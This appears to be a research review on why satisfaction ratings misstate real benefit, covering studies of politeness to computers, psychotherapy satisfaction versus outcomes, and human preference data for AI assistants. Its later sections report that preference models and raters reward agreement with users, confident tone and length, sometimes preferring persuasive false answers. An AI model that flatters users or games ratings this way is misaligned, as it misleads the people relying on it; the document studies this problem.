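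People who believed the AI was caring rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Fewer than half of those who read a description of the AI as manipulative came to believe it. The effect was stronger for people who talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, than for those who talked to a simple program modelled on ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

This difference between the two systems probably arises because a language model responds to the user's tone. Someone who expects kindness writes more warmly, the model answers more warmly, and the conversation confirms what the person expected. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of such a feedback loop. The conversations therefore varied even though the AI was the same, and some of the people who gave higher ratings may really have had better conversations.

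When a company compares two versions of an assistant, a friendly introduction can therefore raise the ratings of either one. If the company describes only the new version as more empathetic, an A/B test measures the effect of the description together with that of the model. Giving both groups the same description removes this advantage, but the ratings would still depend on how the company describes its product, which makes them hard to compare with a competitor's.

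### People are franker about themselves with a machine

Other research seems to contradict the idea that people are polite to computers. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments that compared computer forms with interviews or paper forms. People revealed more about themselves on a computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, or 0.21 without six studies that had unusual results. The difference was 0.62 against face-to-face interviews and 0.20 against paper forms.

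The gap was also larger for sensitive subjects such as drug use or mental health (0.35) than for less sensitive ones (0.16). Opinions about a product belong to the second group, where a computer makes less difference. The gap also shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies published before 1983 to a much lower figure in the early 1990s, but it didn't disappear. Frankness with computers, like politeness to them, may therefore depend partly on how new they are.

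In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues looked for the cause by changing only what people believed. Participants talked about their mood and sleep with an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that a computer program controlled the interviewer and others that a person in another room did. Separately, they chose at random whether a program or a person really controlled it. The analysis covered 154 people, after exclusions that included anyone who had not believed what they were told.

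Participants who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear of being judged, averaging 16.5 compared with 18.6. They also reported trying less to make a good impression. Who was really in control made no difference to either measure. Both measures are self-reports, but Lucas and colleagues (2014) report in a companion article that participants who believed they were talking to a program also displayed sadness more intensely, and that observers judged them more willing to open up.

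Gratch and colleagues also asked participants to rate the system's usability. Those who believed a person was operating it gave slightly lower scores than those who didn't, 68.5 out of 100 compared with 72.5, whereas politeness to an operator should have raised them. A difference of that size could be due to chance. Scores differed more according to whether a person actually operated the interviewer. The version that a person operated scored 73.9 and the automatic one, which made more mistakes, scored 67.2, so the ratings did reflect a real difference in quality.

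People can also behave politely without giving polite ratings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview by loudspeaker. All heard the same distorted recording, but half believed the interviewer was a person and half believed it was a computer. Those who believed it was a person smiled more and filled silences after 47% of the questions, compared with 28% for the others. On a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated the interviewer about equally, although a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest difference.

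The interviewer told a random half of the students that they had got the job. These students rated the interviewer as more likeable, more expert and better at capturing their strengths than the other students did, whether they believed it was a person or a computer. The interview was identical for both groups, so the good news alone raised the ratings. This bias is closer to a reward for flattery than to politeness, since the students gave their ratings on the experimenter's form and not to the interviewer.

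### Whether the two findings fit together

The findings are compatible because they concern different pressures. People hide their drinking from a doctor because they fear being judged, and they feel much less of that fear with a machine. They praise a bad meal because they don't want to offend the cook. A person could tell a health app exactly how much they drink and still give five stars to advice they found useless.

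That makes politeness to machines possible but doesn't show that it exists. Heyselaar's result fits the research on disclosure just as well, since people who don't fear a machine's judgement may not worry about its feelings either. A direct test would randomly vary who asks and have everyone answer questions both about themselves and about the machine, but none of the experiments above did this.

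Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, came closest to testing the two ideas against each other. They reasoned that if human-like features make people treat a computer as a person, people should also hide more from a computer that has them. They sent different versions of an online survey to web users, and 3,047 people completed it. Some versions showed a photograph of a researcher, and some used the respondent's name and referred back to earlier answers.

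These touches made almost no difference. In every version, respondents admitted to an average of about 3.3 out of seven embarrassing facts, such as having used cocaine or not having voted. The main exception was a set of questions about gender roles, where people gave slightly more feminist answers when they saw a woman's photograph than a man's.

Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting may explain why results are stronger there. Students who know they are in an experiment look for clues about its purpose, whereas people filling in a survey at home are distracted and take the questions at face value. This is Orne's argument applied to research on computers. It is only a partial answer to Nass and colleagues, because the survey measured what people said about themselves, not how they rated the computer that asked the questions.

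### From the laboratory to the thumbs button

A thumbs button differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken politeness or change its form. Nass and colleagues' students had just read the computer's praise of itself and then had to answer 21 questions about the computer. A user of ChatGPT or Claude sees two small icons and can ignore them. It is also unclear whom a click addresses, and a user who thinks of it as a report to the company has little reason to be polite.

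Users can also be polite by not voting. In the laboratory, a student who disliked the tutor had to either say so or give a kinder rating than they meant, whereas a user who dislikes an answer can leave it unrated. The votes would then be more favorable than users' opinions even if every vote was sincere, and researchers who examined only the votes would see no sign of this.

A question in the assistant's own words, such as "Did that help?", is much closer to the original experiment. Companies that already run A/B tests could measure the effect by showing the same question to some users as part of the assistant's reply and to others as a notice from the company. Some users are courteous to chatbots, saying goodbye or leaving a heart to end a chat warmly, but they may still rate them honestly.

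Such a test would also have to vary the answers. In most of these experiments everyone rated the same session, so the results can't show whether politeness raises the ratings of some answers more than others, which matters when ratings are used to train a model. The test could randomly assign users answers that are correct or incorrect, and warm or curt. If ratings rose most for warm but incorrect answers when the assistant itself asked for the rating, training on those ratings would favour such answers.

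## What psychotherapy research found about satisfaction and outcome

Psychotherapists try to help people through conversation, and the easiest way to find out whether they succeeded is to ask the client. Since the 1940s, researchers have compared clients' answers with symptom scales, court records and randomised trial results. In general, satisfied clients have improved somewhat more than dissatisfied ones. But in a few trials, most participants said a treatment had helped them when it had no measurable benefit or even left them worse off.

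### How closely satisfaction follows improvement

Many clinics measure satisfaction with the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, or CSQ-8. Its eight questions include whether the service met the client's needs and whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, for a total of 8 to 32. For *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues (2022) gave the questionnaire to 338 outpatients in Trondheim at the end of treatment. The patients also answered four questions about anxiety and depression a few days before treatment and again at the end.

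Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.36 with improvement in symptoms. *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items* (Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.46 in another 467 patients at the same centre, using a shorter form, the CSQ-4. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen patients would also be the one who improved more about 62% of the time with the first correlation and 65% with the second, compared with 50% by chance.

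The gap between the two correlations is small enough to be due to chance, but the wording may also have contributed. One question asks whether the services helped the client deal more effectively with their problems, which is almost a question about outcome. That question makes up a quarter of the short form and an eighth of the long one.

These correlations are about as strong as the 0.4 correlation between rating and benefit in the earlier worked example. There, choosing answers by their rating left people better or worse off depending on how much harm the pleasantness did. Similarly, a clinic that knows only the correlation can expect its most satisfied patients to have improved more than average, but it can't conclude that a change that raises satisfaction will also reduce symptoms. If it redecorated the waiting room and its therapists became more complimentary, every patient might be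 happier with the service but no healthier, and the correlation between patients would stay the same.

Flaws in the measurements also affect the correlation. Both sets of answers come from the same person at about the same time, so someone who fills in the forms on a good day will report fewer symptoms and more satisfaction. That strengthens the correlation even if the treatment did nothing. But a four-question symptom scale is imprecise, and the difference between two scores on it is even less precise, which weakens the correlation.

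In the second Norwegian sample, satisfaction correlated slightly more strongly with how well patients were functioning at the end (0.53) than with how much their symptoms had improved. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence, but people may judge a treatment more by how they feel now than by how much they have improved. If so, a patient whose mild problems did not change could give a better rating than one who arrived in despair and left half recovered.

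Both samples included only patients who answered the questionnaires at the end. As Pedersen and colleagues note, earlier research found that dissatisfied patients are more likely to drop out, so the average satisfaction of those who remain is probably higher than that of all patients who started treatment.

The wording of a question can matter as much as its timing. Sewerynek, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Item Patient-Rated Helpfulness and Improvement as an Alternative to Standardized Questionnaires*, followed 135 young adults in Britain who had cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by instant messaging. CBT works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. About six weeks after the last session, the researchers asked them whether the sessions had been helpful, yes or no, and how much their symptoms and daily life had improved, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to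 "much better".

| What clients were asked | What researchers compared it with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, eight questions | Fall in symptoms | 0.36 |
| Satisfaction, four questions | Fall in symptoms | 0.46 |
| Satisfaction, four questions | Functioning at the end of treatment | 0.53 |
| "Helpful?", yes or no | Fall in anxiety | 0.30 |
| "Helpful?", yes or no | Fall in depression | 0.20 |
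| How much they had improved | Fall in anxiety | 0.45 |
| How much they had improved | Fall in depression | 0.42 |

The question about improvement predicted outcome better. Once the researchers knew a person's answer to it, whether that person had called the sessions helpful added nothing significant. This may be because the improvement question was closer to what the researchers wanted to know, or because its five options carried more information than two. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would be a reason not to rely on a yes-or-no "Was this helpful?"

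When people were asked whether the sessions had helped, a "no" was better evidence of their outcome than a "yes". By the standard of England's National Health Service, 48% of the sample had not recovered, meaning they were still above the cut-off for anxiety or depression. More than half of these people, 27% of the whole sample, said the sessions had helped. Some may have improved a good deal without reaching the cut-off, but the share who said the sessions had helped without having made even a reliable improvement was also 27% of the sample. Very few of those who recovered answered "no", so more than three quarters of the "no" answers came from people who had not recovered.

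Most satisfaction scores are also bunched near the top. *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy* (Hiltunen, Kocys and Perrin-Wallqvist, 2013) studied a Swedish university clinic where trainees offered free therapy. The 25 clients who returned the CSQ-8 averaged 29.1 out of 32. The Norwegian patients averaged 23.7, but their most common score was still 32.

Researchers call this bunching a ceiling effect. A client who feels a little better and one whose life has changed can both score the maximum of 32. The ceiling also makes improvements in therapy harder to detect. Even if the Swedish clinic had doubled the benefit of its therapy, its average satisfaction score could have risen by at most 2.9 points.

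### Why clients overstate the benefit

In 1948 the psychologist Starke Hathaway described what became known as the *hello-goodbye effect*. People who ask for help tend to present their problems at their worst to show that they need it. When they leave, they tend to play the problems down, partly out of courtesy to the therapist. If a man's distress stays at 6 out of 10 but he reports 8 at the first session and 5 at the last, he will seem to have improved by three points.

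David Rennie examined this courtesy in *Clients' Deference in Psychotherapy* (1994). He played 14 clients a recording of the session they had just finished and asked what they had been thinking during it. They described doubts about the therapist's approach that they had kept to themselves. They were afraid of criticising the therapist, wanted to meet the therapist's expectations, made allowances for mistakes and felt indebted. Rennie had too few clients to estimate how common this is, but he showed that a client can object to a session while it is happening and give no sign of it.

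Blanchard and Farber (2016), in *Lying in Psychotherapy*, surveyed 547 clients online about what they had hidden or misrepresented. About 93% said they had lied to their therapist at some point, and nearly three quarters had lied about the therapy itself. More than a quarter had pretended to find it more effective than they did, and a similar share had pretended to like the therapist's comments. Because these figures count anyone who had ever done this, they don't mean that a quarter of satisfaction ratings are false.

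A client's ratings can be so uniformly high that a therapist learns nothing from them. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, a case study, describes L., a man with lifelong depression who was in his fourth course of treatment at a research clinic. He gave every session a nearly perfect score for depth. His therapist's scores for the same sessions varied and were unrelated to his. In the final interview, L. said he had found the therapy very helpful.

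Confidential forms should reduce politeness, but the evidence is mixed. According to Pedersen and colleagues, one study of 100 people found that anonymity changed CSQ-8 scores, while a much larger one using a modified questionnaire found no effect. The Swedish clients gave their very high scores on anonymous forms posted to the clinic's secretary, so they had little reason to fear their therapist would read them. They may still have been grateful for free treatment, or simply pleased with it.

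The wish to look good may explain less of patients' ratings than one would expect. In *The Patient-Perceived Helpfulness of Measures Scale*, Di Malta, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked 514 British therapy patients how useful they had found the questionnaires they filled in during treatment. The answers correlated only 0.1 with a test of social desirability bias but 0.5 with satisfaction with the therapy. Apparently, a good overall impression of therapy can raise ratings of its parts, which makes it harder to tell from those ratings which parts worked.

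Clients can also be sincerely mistaken about how much therapy helped them. Macmillan's *Evaluating Psychotherapies*, a textbook chapter, points out that people often start therapy in a crisis. Crises tend to pass, and the client may credit the therapist with an improvement that would have happened anyway. People who have spent time and money on treatment also want to believe it was worth it. An anonymous form can remove the reason to be polite, but clients still don't know how they would have felt without treatment.

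Clients sometimes benefit from wanting to please. In *This Is Something That Changed My Life*, a study of participants in a trial of ketamine for alcohol problems, one person wondered whether the drug had helped or whether it was "the wish to sort of be a good pupil". After confiding in the staff, this person thought twice before buying a bottle of wine. If that led to less drinking, the wish to please was part of the treatment as well as a source of bias in any rating of it.

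### The Consumer Reports survey

The largest dispute over whether satisfaction counts as evidence began with a survey by *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine. In 1994 the magazine added questions about mental health to its annual survey of 180,000 readers. About 22,000 readers responded, some 7,000 of them answered the mental health questions, and 2,900 of those had seen a mental health professional. The psychologist Martin Seligman, who advised on the survey, presented the results in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (1995).

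The results were very favourable. Of the 426 people who said they had felt very poor when they started therapy, 87% reported feeling at least "so-so" by the time of the survey. People who stayed in therapy longer reported more improvement, and no type of therapy did better than the others. The magazine calculated a single score out of 300 from people's answers about how much the treatment had helped with their specific problem, how satisfied they were, and how much their overall emotional state had changed.

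Seligman argued that such a survey can show how well therapy works in ordinary practice, which clinical trials can't. In a typical trial, researchers recruit people with one diagnosis, assign them to a treatment and stop after a fixed number of sessions. In ordinary practice, clients have several problems, choose their therapist and continue until they feel better or give up, while the therapist changes approach if something isn't working. A treatment that does well in one setting might therefore do poorly in the other.

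Critics accepted that the setting matters but argued that the survey could not show what therapy had caused. Jacobson and Christensen (1996), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, objected that it had no control group, relied on people's memories of how they had felt, and included only readers who chose to reply. The starting point is a particular problem because, if people seek help when they feel worst, many will feel better a year later whatever they do. Whether 87% is impressive therefore depends on how many untreated people would have said the same.

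Seligman knew the survey had no control group, so he looked for substitutes in its data. One was the link between longer therapy and greater improvement, which he thought mere enthusiasm or the passage of time would not explain. But people who are benefiting have a reason to stay, and those who aren't tend to leave, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra sessions added nothing. The survey is good evidence that many clients valued their therapy, but weak evidence of how much it helped them.

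The readers were right that therapy can help. In a meta-analysis of 228 randomised trials of therapy for depression, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) found that 41% of treated patients halved their symptoms, compared with about 17% of those who received usual care. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the magazine's, because halving symptoms is a stricter test than feeling "so-so". But unlike the survey, the trials give an estimate of how many people would have improved anyway. They also show that most treated patients did not have a large improvement, which would be hard to guess from the readers' answers.

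### Grateful participants without better outcomes

In 1935 Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to prevent delinquency among boys in two working-class cities near Boston. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes how the study worked. The staff chose boys aged 5 to 13 whom teachers considered either "difficult" or "average" and matched them in pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. For an average of five and a half years, counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages forced the project to drop some pairs in 1942, leaving 253 pairs.

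The first two follow-ups, in 1948 and 1956, found no effect on officially recorded offending. A Macmillan textbook reports that 66% of the treated "difficult" boys had no juvenile record, compared with 70% of the untreated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the mid-1970s, when the men were about 45, the criminologist Joan McCord located records for 480 of the 506 and collected interviews or questionnaires from 347.

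*A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) found that the treated men had done worse. Among those who had committed at least one crime, 78% of the treated men had committed another, compared with 67% of the controls. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the treated men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, to find their work unsatisfying and to die before the age of 35. They had not done better on any outcome.

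Even so, McCord (1990) reported in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* that about two thirds of the treated men who responded said the programme had helped them. Thirty years after the counsellors had left, the men had little reason to be polite, and any momentary relief was long gone. They remembered an adult who took an interest in them, and they had no way of knowing how their lives would have gone otherwise. Waiting longer to ask therefore doesn't solve this problem. Researchers could tell that the help hadn't worked only by comparing the treated boys with the untreated ones.

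The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. McCord compared many outcomes, so some differences would arise by chance. Welsh and colleagues add that her 1978 analysis compared the two groups as wholes when it should have compared the matched pairs. The assignment was also not perfectly random, since eight boys joined the treated group without a coin toss and brothers of boys already in the study were put in the same group as their brothers. A later check of the original data found that the control boys had started with a small advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics. Welsh's team also followed the men into old age, when 88% were known to have died, and found no overall difference in mortality.

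Psychological debriefing is a more recent example. Soon after a frightening event, a counsellor meets the survivor once, goes through what happened and what they felt, and explains which reactions are normal. Talking early was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of the event keep intruding and the person avoids reminders of it.

*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reported a British trial of 106 people in hospital after a crash. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive an hour-long debriefing within a day or two. Three years later, 61 people answered a follow-up questionnaire. Those who had been debriefed reported more psychiatric symptoms, more pain, more anxiety as car passengers and poorer general functioning. The difference was largest among people who had been badly distressed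 at the start, who tended to remain distressed if they were debriefed but recovered if they were not. Over 40% of the original participants did not answer the questionnaire, so these differences may be partly due to who replied.

A Cochrane review combines all the suitable trials on a medical question. The one by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) included 15 trials and found that a single session of debriefing neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress. In one trial, people who were debriefed had about 2.5 times the odds of PTSD a year later as those who were not. The reviewers recommended that organisations stop making debriefing compulsory.

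Participants often liked debriefing. In an Australian trial, Small and colleagues (2000) compared women who were offered debriefing by a midwife soon after a caesarean or other operative birth with women who received usual care. More than nine in ten of the debriefed women rated the session as helpful or very helpful. Six months later, 17% of them scored as depressed, compared with 14% of the women who had not been debriefed. The difference could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that debriefing caused depression. But the trial shows that nearly everyone can rate a conversation as helpful even when it has no detectable benefit for the problem it was meant to prevent.

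The ratings may still have reflected a real benefit. A woman who has had a frightening birth may value the chance to ask what happened, even if debriefing doesn't lower her risk of depression. But a hospital that offered debriefing to prevent depression and judged it by these ratings would have kept paying for a treatment that didn't prevent it.

### Relief and recovery

Some treatments make people feel better immediately but keep the problem going. Psychologists have studied this most closely in anxiety. Suppose a woman fears that her headaches mean she has a brain tumour. She asks her partner, who says it's nothing, and her fear drops within seconds. This quick relief makes her more likely to ask again the next time her head hurts. Psychologists call this *negative reinforcement*, in which people repeat an action because it removes something unpleasant.

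Reassurance also prevents her from learning. If she had waited, the fear would probably have faded by itself and the headache would have passed. Because she asked, she can attribute her relief to the reassurance rather than to the headache being harmless. Avoidance works similarly. A man who is afraid of lifts feels better when he decides to take the stairs, but he never learns that the lift would have been safe.

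*Responses of Consecutive Patients to Reassurance after Gastroscopy* (Lucock et al., 1997) measured how long reassurance lasted in patients with stomach complaints whose examination had found nothing serious. Just after the doctor told them so, the patients worried less and were less convinced that they were ill. Those with little health anxiety stayed reassured. Among those who were generally anxious about their health, much of the worry had returned within 24 hours, and it was still there a year later. A survey taken as patients left the clinic would have recorded successful reassurance for almost everyone.

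In *exposure therapy*, discomfort comes before relief. The therapist helps someone who fears lifts to ride in one repeatedly, without escaping, until they learn that they can do it and that nothing terrible happens. The first rides are unpleasant, but exposure is among the best-supported treatments for phobias, obsessive-compulsive disorder and PTSD. The therapist also asks clients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to stop seeking reassurance, and so withholds what they most want in the moment.

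In *Does Imaginal Exposure Exacerbate PTSD Symptoms?* (2002), Foa and colleagues examined whether exposure makes people worse. As part of treatment, they had women with PTSD from an assault describe the memory in detail. A minority had a clear increase in symptoms after they began doing this, but in the end they benefited about as much as the others. A rating taken when their symptoms were at their worst would have counted against a treatment that was helping them.

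In *Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (2014), Craske and colleagues reviewed evidence that a fall in fear during an exposure session does not consistently predict how the person does later. They argue that people benefit by learning that what they expected doesn't happen, and that they sometimes learn this best while their fear is still high.

If a therapist used whatever clients rated highest right after each session, clients would probably get more reassurance and less exposure to what they fear, even if every rating were honest. A client with a fear of lifts who felt frightened for an hour can accurately report that the session was unpleasant, but can't yet report whether they will take the lift next month.

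Discomfort is not in itself a sign of good treatment. People also go over a frightening event in debriefing, and it didn't help them. One possible reason is that a single session brings back the memory and stops before the person has learned anything new about it, whereas exposure continues for weeks. Reassurance can be useful, for example when someone asks once whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets a correct answer. The risk from reassurance is greatest when the same person keeps asking about the same fear.

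### What clients' ratings can predict

Clients' opinions during therapy help predict its outcome. The best evidence concerns the *working alliance*, in which client and therapist agree on the goals of the therapy and how to pursue them, and trust each other. Questionnaires measure each of these elements. Flückiger and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between the alliance and the outcome.

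The correlation between alliance and outcome is weaker than the correlations for satisfaction in Norway, but it is harder to achieve because many of the alliance studies took their ratings in the first few sessions, before most of the change had happened. The Norwegian patients rated their satisfaction at the end, when they already knew how they felt. Given two clients, the one with the better alliance would have the better outcome about 59% of the time.

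Sceptics reply that early improvement could cause the good alliance, since a client who feels better after two sessions will think well of the therapist. In a 2020 meta-analysis of studies that took account of such factors, including how ill clients were at the start, Flückiger and colleagues found that the alliance still predicted outcome. The association also appears when outside observers rate the alliance from recordings, so it isn't just an effect of cheerful clients rating everything highly. These findings don't prove that a better alliance causes recovery, because researchers can't randomly assign clients to trust their therapist.

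Unlike "How satisfied are you?", the alliance questions are about things the client can observe, such as whether client and therapist are working on the right problem. A client can know this in the third session, when it is too early to know whether the therapy will succeed. Many clinics now collect such ratings together with symptom scores throughout treatment, a practice called routine outcome monitoring.

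Some researchers object to assuming that symptom scales are right and clients' accounts are wrong when the two disagree. *How do we know whether treatment has failed?* (McLeod, Stänicke and colleagues, 2024) studied 50 teenagers who had up to ten weeks of counselling at English schools. Some weeks after the counselling ended, researchers who were not therapists interviewed the teenagers and asked directly about anything unhelpful. Three raters then read the transcripts and scored how helpful each teenager seemed to have found the counselling.

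These scores correlated at only 0.14 with the fall in the teenagers' distress, although with 50 people the true figure could be as high as 0.40. Sixteen of the 34 teenagers who had made no reliable improvement had a helpfulness score at or above the median, and six of the 16 who had improved had one below it. The two measures agreed for 28 of the 50 teenagers, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

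McLeod and colleagues argue that clients judge counselling by more than their symptoms. The teenagers mentioned getting on better with their families, coping with schoolwork and feeling more confident. The helpfulness scores correlated at about 0.3 with progress towards goals the teenagers had set themselves, which supports this argument. But the scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.4, with how empathic the teenagers had found their counsellor and how strong the bond was. Some teenagers may therefore have called counselling helpful because they liked the counsellor. The study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from real benefits that the symptom scale missed.

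Therapy can also change how people use a symptom scale. A client who has learned to recognise anxiety may report more of it at the end than at the start, when they would have called the same feeling tiredness. Other clients at first present themselves as untroubled, then admit to more distress as they come to trust the therapist. In both cases the scores get worse while the person may be getting better, and the client's own account could be more accurate than the scores.

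Symptom scales are also self-reports, so patients can answer them falsely. Di Malta and colleagues interviewed 15 patients, one of whom had used the forms to mislead their therapist. The hello-goodbye effect distorts symptom scores at the start and end of treatment, and the same courtesy can raise a satisfaction rating on the last day. When a polite patient fills in both forms, the errors are correlated, so a correlation of 0.36 or 0.46 may exaggerate how well satisfaction would match an outcome that doesn't rely on the patient's own report, such as a return to work.

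## What preference data and preference models reward

Developers store the choices people make between pairs of answers, and some publish them. Researchers can use these records to study which answers people choose and what a preference model learns from them, without training a new assistant. People tend to choose correct answers, but they also tend to choose long, confident and agreeable ones.

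### Agreement with the user

Much of this research builds on Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They studied hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic in which paid raters chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. Each feature received a value $\phi_i$ of +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were alike. The researchers then fitted

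$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in scores. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much feature $i$ matters when the answers are otherwise alike. A weight of 0.24 raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%, and no single feature had a much larger effect.

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, and a large preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

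However, agreeing with a user can make an answer better, as when a user says they are vegetarian and the answer gives vegetarian recipes. GPT-4 recorded which answer agreed more with the user, not whether the user was right, so this analysis can't show how much of the effect was sycophancy.

In a second experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They told a model to write deceptive paragraphs supporting each one and used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They then compared these paragraphs with two kinds of correction, a bare "I don't think that's right" and a paragraph explaining the mistake.

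The preference model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, scored the false paragraph higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. This probably reflects length and effort as much as agreement, since a one-line denial is a poor answer. The explained correction usually scored higher than the false paragraph, but for the hardest misconceptions the false paragraph scored higher 45% of the time. Paid raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

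The team also used the Claude 2 preference model to choose among 4,096 answers from the model they had told to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. Always picking a truthful answer when there was one would have left only about 25%. But when the team drew up to 32 answers from a model without those instructions and selected by the same scores, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. The preference model therefore rewarded truth on the whole, but did not reliably reject persuasive falsehoods.

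### Whether the agreement was warranted

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) returned to the question that the 2023 analysis left open. They used a language model to judge first whether each user's claim was valid, then where each answer fell on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The roughly 42,000 examples came from three datasets: hh-rlhf, votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

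In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The last two columns are calculated from the team's counts and cover only pairs in which exactly one answer contained the mistake.

| Dataset | Gap in favour of agreement | Chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Chose the answer that wrongly objected |
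|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 10.6 points | 58% | 41% |
| Arena | 8.6 points | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | 50% | 39% |

People were at most slightly more likely to choose an answer that wrongly agreed with the user. Arena's voters reacted much more strongly against answers that objected to a valid claim. They were right to reject those answers, but a preference model trained on their votes could learn that disagreeing with users is risky in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that this can happen when the data contains many valid claims.

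The preference for agreement also varies widely by topic. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23 points on Arena and 3 points in hh-rlhf. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Someone who asks whether they were right to read their partner's messages may therefore get more flattery from a model trained on Arena's votes than the 8.6-point average suggests.

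The table can't show whether training on these choices would make a model more sycophantic, because it records only how often people prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues showed that the effect also depends on how strongly people prefer it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the choices.

The judgements came from an AI grader, which matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of test examples. Two other AI graders often disagreed with it about individual answers, but all three found a gap in the same direction in every dataset. If the grader's mistakes were random, they would pull the percentages in the table towards 50%, so the real preferences could be somewhat stronger. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that this research doesn't measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

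### Confident answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how reliably paid raters notice mistakes. One group of raters scored answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards, and another marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Getting facts wrong or misrepresenting a text the user had supplied lowered it much less.

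The raters also had trouble judging factual accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement less true. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found more faults in it.

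To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Paid raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The raters also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

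The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, because they knew what they were testing. Still, the result suggests that asking raters to look specifically for factual errors doesn't solve the problem, because tone affects that judgement too. Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, though part of this may be legitimate, since a good answer can also sound more assertive.

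### Length, formatting and tone on Arena

Arena's visitors ask whatever they like and vote on two answers without knowing which models wrote them. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's creators chose paired comparisons because they couldn't get so many people to apply the same grading rules. The votes therefore reflect whatever each visitor values.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare answers to 10,000 Arena questions from 2024 on a list of traits. Its measure of strength is roughly the same kind of gap as in the table above. Voters favoured the more structured answer by 17 points, the longer one by 16, the more factually correct one by 11 and the more confident one by 10. Answers that admitted more uncertainty or limitations lost by 5 points. These traits overlap, so a confident answer may win partly because it is also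 longer or more accurate.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated the traits' effects together to separate them, using 128,317 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most, mainly because voters rejected very inaccurate answers. An answer scored 7 beat one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but one scored 10 beat one scored 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time.

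These figures imply that length can outweigh a moderate loss of accuracy. In Fradkin and colleagues' model, an average voter would choose an answer scored 7 over a perfect one about 52% of the time if the lower-scored answer were one standard deviation longer and the two were otherwise alike. They also estimate that 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy. However, the AI judge's mistakes may make accuracy look less important to voters than it is, and longer answers may include useful details that an accuracy score doesn't capture.

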